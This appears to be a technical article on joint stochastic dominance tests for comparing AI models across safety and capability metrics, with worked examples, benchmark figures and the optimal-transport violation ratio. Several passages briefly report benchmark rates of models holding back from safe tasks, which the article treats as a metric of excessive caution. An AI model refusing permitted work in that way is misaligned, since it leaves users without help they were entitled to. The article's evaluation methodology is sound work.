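# Joint dominance tests for comparing AI models on several safety and capability metrics

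## What a joint comparison asks that separate leaderboards do not

A joint dominance test is a statistical method for comparing two AI models on several metrics at once, such as accuracy, helpfulness and freedom from harmful content. It checks whether one model is at least as good as the other across its whole distribution of scores, including which good and bad scores occur together. Probabilists developed the theory between the 1950s and the 1970s, and economists later used it to compare populations on income, health and schooling without having to decide how much each one counts. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) adapted it to compare language models on several metrics in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*.

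### From a table of scores to a ranking

Each model has a table of scores, with one row per output (such as an answer to a prompt or an attempt at a task) and one column per metric. Each row is that output's score vector. X denotes a score vector drawn at random from model A's outputs, and Y denotes one drawn from model B's. Higher is better on every metric, so an evaluator must first flip any score where lower is better, such as toxicity.

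Each column gives the marginal distribution of one metric, which is how often each score occurs on it regardless of the other metrics. The full rows give the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of scores occurs. Many joint distributions can have the same marginals.

A leaderboard for one metric usually ranks models by their mean score on that metric. A combined leaderboard typically averages several metrics into one score. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) audits a public leaderboard whose first version ranked models by the unweighted mean of six benchmark accuracies. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use financial tools, ranks 13 models by the unweighted mean of nine normalized metrics.

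Averaging the metrics into one score discards information about which scores occur together. The mean of the row averages equals the average of the column means, so shuffling the scores in one column would pair them with different scores on the other metrics but leave the combined score unchanged. A ranking can also stay stable under different weights without reflecting these pairings. When *FinTrace* dropped each metric in turn, the order of the models barely changed, but every ranking was still based on averages that such shuffling would not affect.

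A robot-control model's separate success and safety rates may not show how often it completes a task unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored such models on task success and on compliance with safety limits such as maximum contact force. On a set of tabletop tasks, OpenVLA-7B stayed within the limits in 77.4% of runs and VLA-Adapter in 82.0%. Yet OpenVLA-7B had the lowest rate of unsafe successes of any model, 10.8%, because many of its unsafe runs also failed at the task. That figure cannot be calculated from its success and safety rates alone. VLA-Adapter succeeded in 97.6% of runs, so at most 2.4% were unsafe failures. Since 18% of its runs were unsafe, at least 15.6% must have been unsafe successes.

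Some evaluators therefore report the combinations directly. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts every episode into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. In *BeSafe-Bench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) did something similar for 13 agents working on websites, phones and simulated robots, and found that even the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks safely. These breakdowns do not provide a rule for deciding which of two models is better. Joint dominance is one such rule, and it builds on a simpler rule for a single metric.

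### Dominance on one metric

On one metric, A first-order dominates B if A is at least as likely as B to exceed every threshold. In terms of cumulative distribution functions, where $F_X(t)$ is the probability that A scores t or less, the condition is

$$F_X(t) \le F_Y(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The inequality is "less than or equal to" because a better model is less likely to get low scores. Equivalently, A's 10th percentile is at least B's, A's median is at least B's, and so on for every percentile.

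Suppose a grader marks five answers from each of two models, A and B, out of 10. From worst to best, A's marks are 4, 6, 7, 9 and 9, and B's are 3, 6, 6, 8 and 9. A dominates B because each of its marks is at least as high as B's mark in the same position. If A's marks were instead 1, 8, 9, 10 and 10, its mean would rise from 7.0 to 7.6, further ahead of B's 6.4, but it would no longer dominate because its worst mark would be lower than B's. An evaluator who cares mostly about avoiding terrible answers could then sensibly pick B.

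For a pass/fail metric, the only threshold that matters is the one between fail and pass. One model dominates another on such a metric if it has a higher pass rate, which a leaderboard of pass rates already shows.

### Three equivalent definitions of joint dominance

With several metrics, two score vectors may have no natural order. For example, a harmless but useless output scores higher on safety than a useful but harmful one, but lower on usefulness, so neither is better overall. We write x ≥ y only when x is at least as high as y on every metric. Model A jointly dominates model B if any of the following three equivalent conditions holds.

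- For every increasing function u, the expected value of u(X) is at least the expected value of u(Y). "Increasing" means that u never falls when a score rises.
- For every upper set U, the probability that X lies in U is at least the probability that Y does. An upper set is a collection of score vectors that an output cannot leave by improving.
- There is a coupling of the two models in which A's score is at least B's on every metric in every matched pair. A coupling is a way of matching the outputs of two models that leaves each model's own distribution unchanged.

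A function u is a way of valuing outputs, so the condition on increasing functions means that every evaluator who thinks higher scores are never worse rates A at least as highly as B on average, whatever weights or interactions between metrics they assume. An upper set is a standard that outputs can meet, such as "harmless", or "harmless and at least 7 out of 10 for helpfulness". The coupling need not match answers to the same prompt, so A can dominate B and still do worse on particular prompts, as long as it makes up for them on others.

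Most of the equivalence has a short proof. If there is a coupling in which A is never worse, then u(X) is at least u(Y) in every matched pair, so the same holds on average. The condition on upper sets is a special case of the condition on functions, because the function that equals 1 inside an upper set and 0 outside it is increasing. Conversely, for any increasing u, the outputs where u is above a given level form an upper set, and combining these sets across all levels recovers u. *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* (Mosler and Scarsini, 1991) explains this last argument in more general terms.

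The hard step is showing that the upper-set condition implies a coupling. When the two tables have the same number of rows, this follows from Hall's marriage theorem, which guarantees a complete matching whenever every group has at least as many possible partners as members. For any group of k outputs from B, let U be the set of all score vectors at least as good as some member of the group. U is an upper set containing at least k of B's outputs, so by assumption it also contains at least k of A's. Each of those outputs from A could partner some member of the group, so the group has at least k possible partners, as the theorem requires.

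For general distributions, the result is usually called Strassen's theorem, after a 1965 paper by Volker Strassen. The name is a little misleading because Strassen mentioned this use of his work only briefly, as *Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019) points out. Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien stated the result explicitly in *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces* (1977). Rioux and colleagues base their test on the coupling version in chapter 6 of *Stochastic Orders*, the standard textbook by Moshe Shaked and George Shanthikumar.

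*Multidimensional first-order dominance comparisons of population wellbeing* (Arndt, Siersbæk and Østerdal, 2015) gives an example of dominance between two imaginary populations, compared on income and health. In population f, 40% of people are well off on both, 25% on income only, 25% on health only and 10% on neither. In population g, each of the four groups makes up 25%. To couple the populations, we match as many people as possible with someone in the same position. This leaves 15% of f, all well off on both, to match with 15% of g who are well off on neither. Nobody in f has a partner who is better off in any respect, so f dominates g.

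### A worked example: harmless and helpful

The example below uses two pass/fail metrics, harmless and helpful, with invented figures. Developers care about this combination. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), for example, describes an OpenAI training method whose reward covers both safety and helpfulness.

| Output is | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| harmless and helpful | 64% | 80% |
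| harmless only | 18% | 0% |
| helpful only | 18% | 0% |
| neither | 0% | 20% |

A is harmless on 64% + 18% = 82% of outputs and helpful on 82%. B scores 80% on each, so A leads on both leaderboards and on any weighted average of the two scores.

With two pass/fail metrics, only four upper sets need checking, because the models always tie on the other two, the empty set and the set of all outputs.

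| Upper set | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless and helpful | 64% | 80% | B |
| harmless | 82% | 80% | A |
| helpful | 82% | 80% | A |
| harmless or helpful, or both | 100% | 80% | A |

Neither model dominates the other, because A fails the check for outputs that are both harmless and helpful, and B fails the other three checks. A never fails on both harmlessness and helpfulness in the same output, while each of B's outputs fails on both or neither.

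Reasonable evaluators can disagree about whether to prefer A or B. Suppose an output is worth 1 if it passes both metrics, 0 if it fails both, a if it is only harmless, and b if it is only helpful, where a and b are between 0 and 1. Then A's expected value is 0.64 + 0.18(a + b), and B's is 0.80. A has the higher expected value when a + b exceeds 0.16/0.18, or about 0.89.

The averaged score corresponds to a = b = ½, and A wins by 0.82 to 0.80. If a company can only use answers that are both harmless and helpful, a and b are both 0, and B wins by a wide margin. An evaluator who gives no credit to harmful answers, however helpful, sets b to 0 and prefers A only if a harmless but useless answer is worth more than 89% as much as a good one. Someone who mainly wants to avoid outputs that fail on both counts will set a and b close to 1 and choose A. The average is one position among these, so a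 leaderboard that reports only the average hides the disagreement.

The joint comparison assumes that more helpfulness never makes an output worse. If "helpful" means giving the user what they asked for, this is false for requests for weapons instructions, because a harmful answer does more damage the more useful it is. An evaluator whose data includes such requests needs a different definition of helpfulness before any dominance claim will represent their views.

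Arndt and colleagues give a similar example. In their population f, 65% of people are well off in income and 65% in health, compared with 60% for each in population h. But 50% of h are well off in both, compared with 40% of f, so neither population dominates.

### What joint dominance implies for each metric

If A jointly dominates B, then A dominates B on every metric separately. For any metric and any threshold, the score vectors that exceed the threshold on that metric form an upper set, so A's score vector is at least as likely as B's to be in it, which is first-order dominance on that metric.

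The reverse is not true in general, as the harmless/helpful example shows, but it holds when both models have the same dependence between metrics. Mosler and Scarsini present this result in detail. Having the same dependence means that percentile ranks on different metrics go together in the same pattern, called a copula, for both models. To see why this is enough, suppose we draw one set of percentile ranks from the shared copula, one rank for each metric, and look up both models' scores at those ranks. Dominance on each metric means that A's score is at least B's at every rank, so this procedure is a coupling in which A is never worse.

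Suppose A still passed each metric on 82% of outputs and B on 80%, but harmlessness and helpfulness were independent in both models. A would pass both metrics on 67.2% of outputs and B on 64%. A would pass at least one on 96.8% and B on 96%. A would then dominate, so the deadlock in the example comes entirely from the difference in dependence between the two models.

The other consequence is that two models with identical marginals can never strictly dominate each other, however different their joint distributions are. Suppose A dominates B and the two have the same marginals. In the coupling, A's score minus B's is never negative on any metric. Both models have the same mean on each metric, so the average difference is zero (assuming the means are finite, which is always true for bounded scores). Since the difference is never negative and averages zero, it must be zero with probability one.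 The matched outputs therefore have the same scores on every metric, and the joint distributions are identical. Scarsini and Shaked (1990), in *Some conditions for stochastic equality*, start from this fact and derive several variations on it.

A model C could pass each metric on 80% of outputs, as model B from the example does, but with independent results on the two metrics. C would then pass both metrics on only 64% of outputs, while B passes both on 80%. Many evaluators would prefer B's pattern for this reason. B still does not dominate C, because C would pass at least one metric on 96% of outputs and B does so on only 80%.

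The joint order does not give a model credit for better dependence between metrics. Moving from separate leaderboards to joint dominance can turn a win into no verdict, but it cannot turn a tie or a loss into a win. Rioux and colleagues present their test as a way to capture the dependencies between metrics, which for exact dominance is true only in this one-sided sense. An evaluator who wants to give credit for passing several metrics on the same output should measure the rate of such outputs directly.

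### When neither model dominates

Dominance is a partial order. It is transitive, so if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z. This follows from the inequalities for upper sets. If two models dominate each other, their joint distributions are the same. For some pairs, neither model dominates the other, and "neither" is then the correct answer. This is different from a tie, since A and B in the example are far from equal and have strengths that evaluators can weigh differently. An averaged score or a mean win rate (how often a model beats its rivals, averaged over metrics) nearly always produces a ranking, but only because someone has chosen how to trade the metrics off.

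As metrics are added, it becomes more likely that neither model dominates. Adding a metric can remove a dominance result but can never create one, because joint dominance on the longer list implies joint dominance on the shorter list. Readers of a dominance claim should therefore ask which metrics the evaluator left out. The number of conditions also grows quickly. Two pass/fail metrics give four upper sets to check, three give 18, four give 166 and five give 7,579.

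Exact dominance is hard to satisfy even with few metrics. In *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, Müller and Wiesel (2026) give the example of multivariate normal scores, where one distribution can dominate another only if the two have the same variances and correlations, which real models will essentially never have. They also note that when B always gets the same score, A fails to dominate it if even one possible output of A scores lower. Evaluators therefore mostly use a violation ratio, which measures how far A falls short of dominating B.

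More data will not necessarily help. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that close ranks on public leaderboards for AI agents often do not support naming a winner between two systems, partly because of statistical uncertainty, which a larger sample can reduce. But the percentages in the harmless/helpful example are exact, so more outputs would not change the share that pass both, which is 64% for A and 80% for B.

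An extra assumption about values can sometimes settle the comparison. Economists often assume that two goods are substitutes, which here means that one harmless-only output and one helpful-only output are together worth at least as much as one fully good output and one fully bad one (a + b ≥ 1). Every evaluator who accepts this prefers A, and Arndt and colleagues show that the same assumption settles their own example in favour of population f. The opposite assumption, a + b ≤ 1, does not decide between A and B, because A still leads when the sum is between 0.89 and 1, and B leads when it is lower.

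## Preparing scores that can be compared jointly

The comparisons so far use a table in which every row has a score on every metric. Evaluation results often do not come in that form, and the choices an evaluator makes while building the table can change the outcome of the comparison.

### Putting every metric on the same unit

The unit of analysis is what each row of the score table represents, such as an output, an attempt at a task or a whole benchmark. A mathematics benchmark and a refusal benchmark use different prompts, so no output has both an accuracy score and a refusal score, and the two metrics have no joint distribution at the prompt level. Joining the two tables by pairing rows at random makes the metrics independent for both models, so joint dominance reduces to dominance on each metric separately.

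The problem can also arise within one benchmark. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how models that direct robots respond to hazards. Two of its metrics are how often a model goes ahead with tasks it should refuse and how often it holds back from safe tasks, and no task counts towards both.

The most direct remedy is to score every output on every metric. Rioux and colleagues used a dataset with nine scores for each response, from 12 models on up to 5,000 prompts. Scoring this way multiplies the grading work and is only useful on prompts where every metric can vary. Nearly all answers to algebra questions are harmless, for example, so scoring them for harmlessness adds almost no information.

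Another remedy is to use agent tasks that yield both success and safety violations. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, put 12 models in the role of copilot in simulated aircraft emergencies, with 73 tasks and three runs per task. Their counts give this joint table for all 2,628 runs:

| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task complete | 1,024 | 20 |
| Task incomplete | 1,308 | 276 |

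Unsafe runs also nearly always failed at the task. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) found the opposite for an agent operating a computer, which completed every task, 62.2% of them safely and 37.8% unsafely. The relationship between safety and success depends heavily on the tasks, so a joint result from one environment may not carry over to another. Such environments also take a lot of work to build, which limits the number of tasks.

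Published summaries of these runs may not be enough for a joint test. In the aircraft tasks, gemini-3.5-flash completed 59.4% of runs safely and avoided violations in 99.5%, compared with 58.9% and 90.4% for qwen3.7-max. Gemini leads on both measures, but to jointly dominate Qwen, it must also complete at least as many tasks when unsafe completions are counted. Qwen had 21 unsafe runs. If three or more of them completed the task, Qwen finished more tasks than Gemini and neither model dominates. The summary rates do not show how many unsafe runs completed the task, so the evaluator needs the record of each run.

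Some scoring schemes discard the information altogether. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attempts at office tasks into safe completions, deferrals to the user, and unsafe attempts. The unsafe category includes both attempts that achieved the user's goal and attempts that didn't, so readers cannot calculate the rate of unsafe successes from the categories.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) uses matched pairs of tasks as the unit. Each pair contains a suspicious request, where the agent should withhold a prohibited action, and a legitimate request with the same business goal. Agents handled both tasks correctly in 5,213 of 6,594 pairs, only the suspicious one in 579, only the legitimate one in 747, and neither in 55. But the two scores in a pair come from separate runs, so there is little dependence between them to measure. For each of the 12 models, the share of pairs with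 both tasks correct is within 1.5 percentage points of the product of the model's safety and completion rates, which is the share expected if the two were independent. A joint test on these pairs would probably add little to separate tests.

The last option is to treat each benchmark as a single unit, with one row of average scores. This works with results that developers already publish, but a suite of 15 benchmarks gives only 15 rows, however many prompts it contains. A later section covers tests for this case.

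### Making higher scores better

If lower values of a metric are better, negating them is usually enough to make higher scores better. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that navigate in real time, records whether each episode succeeds or fails and counts collisions and traffic violations. An episode with three collisions would get a collision score of −3.

Metrics whose best value lies in the middle of their range need more care. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's expressed belief in a claim moves towards the user's. A score of 0 is ideal, a positive score means that the model defers to the user, and a negative score means that it moves the other way. Taking minus the absolute value makes higher scores better, but it turns random error into apparent failure, because a model whose true score is 0 will rarely get an estimate of exactly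 0. Each score is a slope fitted across several prompts about one claim, so the natural unit is the claim rather than the prompt. The study has 349 claims.

A model can also score well on a metric for a bad reason. In *EmbodiSafety*'s single-image tasks, Qwen3.5-4B held back from only 1.9% of safe tasks, one of the lowest rates of any model. But it also went ahead with 64.7% of the tasks where it should have refused, asked a question or taken precautions. A metric for excessive caution should therefore always appear with one for insufficient caution.

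### Choosing a scale

Exact dominance depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching a metric in the same way for both models cannot change it. The violation ratio, however, adds up A's shortfalls across all metrics and divides by the total difference between the models, so metrics with larger numbers count for more.

Suppose A always scores 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 0.9 out of 1 for safety, while B always scores 7 and 1. With squared differences, the violation ratio "A over B" depends on the units as follows:

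| Helpfulness scale | Safety scale | A's shortfall | Total difference | Violation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 101 | 99% |

The models are the same in every row. A tolerance therefore only makes sense together with the scale it was set for.

Raw scores are reasonable when the metrics share a meaningful unit, for example when all are pass/fail. Otherwise, a common choice is to divide each metric by its standard deviation across all models. This gives rare events a large weight. If 1% of outputs fail a safety check, the standard deviation of the pass/fail score is about 0.1, so a pass and a fail are 10 standard deviations apart. If half of outputs fail, they are 2 apart. After squaring, a failure on the first check counts about 25 times as much as a failure on the second. An evaluator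 may want this if the rare failure is serious, but should choose that weighting deliberately.

Ranks are less sensitive than raw scores to extreme values. Rioux and colleagues describe a rank transformation for one of the methods they compare with their own. It replaces each score with its value on the pooled cumulative distribution, which is the share of all models' scores on that metric that are no higher. Every metric then runs from 0 to 1, but the sizes of the gaps between the original scores are lost, and adding a third model to the pool can change the violation ratio between the first two.

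With the pooled distribution, the gap between a pass and a fail also depends on how many outputs pass. A pass becomes 1 and a fail becomes the overall failure rate, so the gap equals the overall pass rate. It is 0.99 for a check that 99% of outputs pass and 0.1 for one that 10% pass. Giving tied scores their average rank avoids this, because the gap is then always one half.

Both models' scores must be transformed in the same way, whatever the method. Standardizing each model's scores by that model's own mean would erase the difference the test is meant to detect.

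### Ordinal scores and ties

Many safety scores are ordered categories rather than measurements. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade conversations from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, then maps the grades to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Equal spacing counts a move from the worst grade to the next as much as a move between the two best, which few people would accept for severe failures. A high average can also hide these failures, so the study reports the rate of the worst grade separately. For a violation ratio, the evaluator should choose the spacing deliberately or use one of the ordinal tests described later.

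Scores like these produce many ties. Three pass/fail metrics allow only eight possible score vectors, so thousands of outputs reduce to eight counts per model. Ties do not harm the comparison, since matching two identical vectors involves no shortfall. Adding random noise to break them would create differences that are not in the data.

### Metrics that count one property twice

The nine metrics in Rioux and colleagues' data include BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and BARTScore, which all measure how closely a response resembles a reference answer. Because the cost function sums over metrics, resemblance counts about four times unless the evaluator corrects for it. The simplest correction is to choose one metric per property in advance, or to average the near-duplicates into one. Exact dominance is less sensitive to this overlap, because adding a copy of a metric, or any increasing function of the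 existing metrics, doesn't change the verdict.

A joint test can be pointless when the metrics are nested. *EmbodiSafety* scores responses on three levels: choosing the right kind of response, identifying the hazard, and proposing a workable action. A response can pass a level only if it passed the one before, so there are only four possible score vectors, ordered from worst to best. Testing joint dominance therefore only requires comparing the three pass rates. On single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed the three levels in 72.6%, 69.6% and 56.1% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 70.6%, 67.7% and 55.8%, so Claude dominates in this sample. On tasks with a sequence of images, GPT-6 Astra leads by 0.2 percentage points on the first level and trails on the other two, so neither dominates. To capture how the three skills occur together, a test would need to score each skill separately, whether or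 not the response passed the others.

### Repeated runs

A model often gives different results across runs of the same task. In Yuan and colleagues' aircraft tasks, 30.6% of the 876 model-task pairs had both successes and failures across three runs.

Averaging the runs for each prompt before testing discards information about which scores occurred together. Suppose one model alternates between harmless but useless answers and helpful but harmful ones, while another alternates between answers that are both helpful and harmless and answers that are neither. Both models average 0.5 on each metric. Keeping each run as its own row preserves the difference, provided that every prompt has the same number of runs and the later resampling keeps a prompt's runs together. The resampling must also keep other related rows together, such as the tasks in *EmbodiSafety* that share an image.

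An evaluator who cares about reliability may prefer to score each task by its worst run, and this choice can change which model ranks higher. In BARC-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash was safe in all five attempts on 23.6% of tasks, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The order reverses for tasks with at least one safe attempt, at 46.4% for Gemini and 51.8% for DeepSeek.

### Using one common set of prompts

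Both models should answer the same prompts, since otherwise the one with easier prompts may look better. Shared prompts also make the comparison more precise because their difficulty affects both models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which of two models ranks higher held up only after accounting for this pairing and for the number of comparisons.

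Models tested on the same prompts may have usable scores for different subsets of them. Botas and colleagues used two language models as judges and dropped a response when the judges disagreed too much or found it uninformative, so each model lost different prompts. To check whether this affected the ranking, they rescored eight leading models on only the prompts that were usable for all of them. That left 2,434 of 5,001 conversational prompts and 940 of 1,894 prompts that gave the model a task to carry out. The ranking on the task prompts did not change, and on the conversational prompts only three statistically tied models changed places.

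The check suggests that uneven exclusions did not drive the rankings. It cannot show how the models compare on the discarded half, where some responses may have been unusable because the model was evasive. The common set also tends to shrink as more models are added. Using a separate common set for each pair of models keeps more data, but the results may be inconsistent. Model A can dominate B on one set of prompts, and B can dominate C on another, without A dominating C on a third.

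The way missing scores are handled can change a model's results. Zhao and Lin excluded 174 legitimate tasks in which the agent asked for verification and the environment had no scripted reply. Counting them as failures lowers one model's rate of fully correct pairs by 7.7 percentage points.

### Allowing for judge error

Errors by the judge, often another language model, can reorder models with similar scores. Cui and colleagues had two other judges rescore the same responses from five models. No score moved by more than 1.5 percentage points, yet one judge reordered three models on the single-image tasks:

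| Model | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| EmbodiSafety-4B | 52.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.3% | 51.6% |

A judge that scores both models equally harshly distorts the comparison less. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that 12 judges differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point essay scale, although their scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Gautam and colleagues argue that such offsets largely cancel in the difference between two models. They cancel only if the same version of the same judge scores both models. In Sunkavalli's study, changing a judge's version shifted scores by up to 133 points.

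A judge's errors do not cancel out when it errs more often in one direction than the other. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that accepted 10.4% of the required elements that were missing from answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. At these rates, true pass rates of 60% and 80% would appear as about 64% and 82%. The weaker model gains more because it has more failures that the judge can wrongly accept.

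Halo is the error that matters most for a joint test. It occurs when a judge's overall impression of an output influences its score on each metric, so good scores occur together more often than they should. Halo can change the joint verdict even when every average stays the same. In the earlier harmless/helpful example, neither model dominated. If halo made the judge pass or fail each output on both metrics together, A would appear to pass both on 82% of outputs and B on 80%, so A would dominate.

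Sunkavalli found that scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the halo effect, but found no credible evidence that the judges showed more of it than trained human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate judgments to reduce the effect. Adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

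Automatic scoring rules also need checking. Zhao and Lin's original scorer was right on 178 of 284 test cases designed to expose its errors, and their revised version was right on 266.

### Data checklist

- Every row is one unit with a separate score on every metric.
- Both models have the same prompts, settings and number of runs per prompt.
- Higher is better on every metric, including those whose best value was in the middle.
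- The evaluator fixed the scale before seeing the results and has tried at least one other.
- No property has extra weight merely because several metrics measure it.
- Each row records its prompt, its run and any material it shares with other rows.
- The report gives the number of missing scores for each model and shows the result with them counted as failures.
- One version of one judge scored both models, with a separate call for each metric, and the evaluator checked a sample against human scores and a second judge.

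## Computing how far one model falls short of dominating another

The joint violation ratio of Rioux and colleagues is A's shortfall as a share of the total difference between the models. It extends an older ratio for a single metric.

### The violation ratio on one metric

The older ratio comes from del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017), in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*. Let $Q_X(s)$ be A's score at percentile rank s, so that $Q_X(0.5)$ is A's median, and let $Q_Y(s)$ be the same for B. The ratio "A over B" is

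$$\varepsilon(A,B)=\frac{\int_0^1 \big(Q_Y(s)-Q_X(s)\big)_+^2\,ds}{\int_0^1 \big(Q_Y(s)-Q_X(s)\big)^2\,ds},$$

where $(z)_+$ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The denominator adds up the squared gaps between the two models at every percentile. The numerator counts only the percentiles where A is behind. The ratio is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A.

In the earlier example, A has the higher mean, but its worst answer scores lower than B's. A's marks are 1, 8, 9, 10 and 10, and B's are 3, 6, 6, 8 and 9. From worst to best, A's lead is −2, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The squares of these gaps add up to 22, and A's one shortfall, −2, contributes 4 of that, so the ratio for "A over B" is 4/22, or 0.18. The ratio for "B over A" is 18/22, or 0.82. On one metric the two ratios always add up to 1, because each gap is a shortfall for one of the models.

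Del Barrio and colleagues show that half the numerator is the smallest total squared distance the two distributions must move for A to dominate. In the example, both worst marks would move to 2, for a total squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2, which is half the numerator of 4.

In their calculations for normal distributions, the model with the higher mean has a ratio of 0 if both models have the same spread. If A's standard deviation is 1.5 times B's, A's mean must exceed B's by 0.341 times B's standard deviation for a ratio of 0.10, by 0.455 times for 0.05 and by 0.697 times for 0.01. With normal scores, the model with the higher mean always has a ratio below one half.

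Before the joint version existed, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) applied a test of this kind to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. Their test was based on dominance between single scores, so they first had to combine several metrics into one.

### Extending the ratio to several metrics

On one metric, comparing percentiles amounts to matching A's worst output with B's worst, the second worst with the second worst, and so on. Of all the ways to match the two models' outputs (couplings), this one gives the lowest average of any convex function of the gap, including the squared gap and the squared shortfall. The numerator is therefore the lowest average squared shortfall that any coupling can achieve, and the denominator is the lowest average squared gap. Both are optimal transport problems, so unlike percentiles, they extend to any number of metrics.

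For d metrics, Rioux and colleagues choose a function h that turns a shortfall on one metric into a cost, and add up the costs over metrics:

$$c(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} h(y_i-x_i).$$

Write $\mathrm{OT}_h$ for the lowest average cost over all couplings. The joint violation ratio is

$$\varepsilon_h(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{OT}_h}{\mathrm{OT}_{\bar h}},\qquad \bar h(z)=h(z)+h(-z).$$

The function $\bar h$ includes gaps in both directions, so the denominator is the total difference between the models. The denominator is never smaller than the numerator, so the ratio is between 0 and 1. If the numerator and denominator are both zero, the ratio is 0 by convention.

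Suppose h(z) is 0 when z ≤ 0 and positive otherwise, as with the hinge, $h(z)=(z)_+$, and its square. Then a matched pair has a penalty of 0 only if A's output is at least as good on every metric. If a coupling's average penalty is 0, A is never worse in it, which is the definition of joint dominance.

The harmless/helpful example is small enough to solve by hand with the hinge. Model A passes both metrics on 64% of outputs and exactly one on 36%. Model B passes both on 80% and neither on 20%. The best coupling is:

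| Share of pairs | A's output passes | B's output passes | A's shortfall | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | both | both | 0 | 0 |
| 16% | one | both | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | one | neither | 0 | 1 |

The shortfall is at least 0.16 under any coupling, because the share of outputs that pass both metrics is 16 percentage points higher for B than for A, and those extra outputs must be paired with outputs from A that fail at least one metric. Likewise, the gain is at least 0.20, because 20% of B's outputs fail both metrics and A has no such outputs to pair with them. The total difference is therefore 0.36. The ratio is 0.16/0.36 = 0.44 for A over B and 0.20/0.36 = 0.56 for B over A.

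On each metric alone, A leads by 82% to 80%, so its ratio is 0. The entire 0.44 comes from which passes occur together.

### What the cost function decides

The plain hinge has a simple property that limits what the ratio can reveal. In any matched pair, A's gains minus its shortfalls equal the difference between the two sets of scores. The average of that difference is the same for every coupling. Call it D: A's lead in mean score, added up over the metrics. If W is the total difference, Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, proves that the smallest shortfall is (W − D)/2 and that one coupling is best in both directions. The ratio is then

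$$\varepsilon(A,B)=\frac12\left(1-\frac{D}{W}\right).$$

In the example, W is 0.36 and D is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, which gives 0.44 again.

By the formula, A has the smaller ratio whenever its means have the higher total. Dependence between metrics changes W, and therefore how far the ratio is from one half, but never which side of one half it is on. If an evaluator prefers B because it passes both metrics more often, the two ratios will not reflect that preference. The ratio is useful for judging whether A comes close to dominating B, but much less useful for choosing between them.

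The squared hinge can rank two models differently from their means, because it weights large shortfalls more heavily. Suppose A's marks are 1, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and B's are 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5. A's mean is higher, and its ratio with the plain hinge is 3/7, or 0.43. With the squared hinge it is 9/13, or 0.69, because one shortfall of 3 outweighs four gains of 1. Safety evaluators often want large shortfalls to count for more. Squaring makes no difference for pass/fail metrics, where every gap is 0 or 1.

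Squaring means that the ratios in the two directions may no longer add up to 1 when there are several metrics. If A's outputs score (3, 0) and (1, 1) and B's score (0, 0) and (1, 1), A dominates B and has a ratio of 0, but B's ratio over A is 6/7 rather than 1. This happens because the coupling that minimizes A's shortfall differs from the one that minimizes the total difference. An evaluator should therefore compute each direction separately.

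The other drawback is that "almost dominates" may no longer be transitive. Müller and Wiesel construct three distributions for which the squared ratio is 1/11 between the first and second, 1/11 between the second and third, and 1/6 between the first and third. With a tolerance of 1/10, almost-dominance therefore holds for the first two comparisons but not for the last. The plain hinge stays transitive for any tolerance up to one half, because mean leads add up along a chain and the total difference between its ends is at most the sum of the differences at each step.

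Müller and Wiesel also use a different denominator, the shortfall plus D, which requires solving only one transport problem. For the plain hinge, this denominator is A's total gain, so their coefficient for the example is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. This coefficient is easy to confuse with the violation ratio, but it reaches 1 when the mean scores have equal totals, where the violation ratio is one half.

### Exact solutions

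With N outputs from each model, finding the best coupling is a linear program. Its N² variables are the weights $P_{kl}$ on matching A's output k with B's output l. The program minimizes the sum of each weight times the cost of its match, subject to the weights for each output adding up to 1/N. With 5,000 outputs per model, there are 25 million variables.

The program is much smaller if many outputs have identical scores. With three pass/fail metrics, it needs at most 8 × 8 = 64 variables, however many outputs there are. Evaluators who use only a few such metrics can solve it exactly and quickly, without the approximations below.

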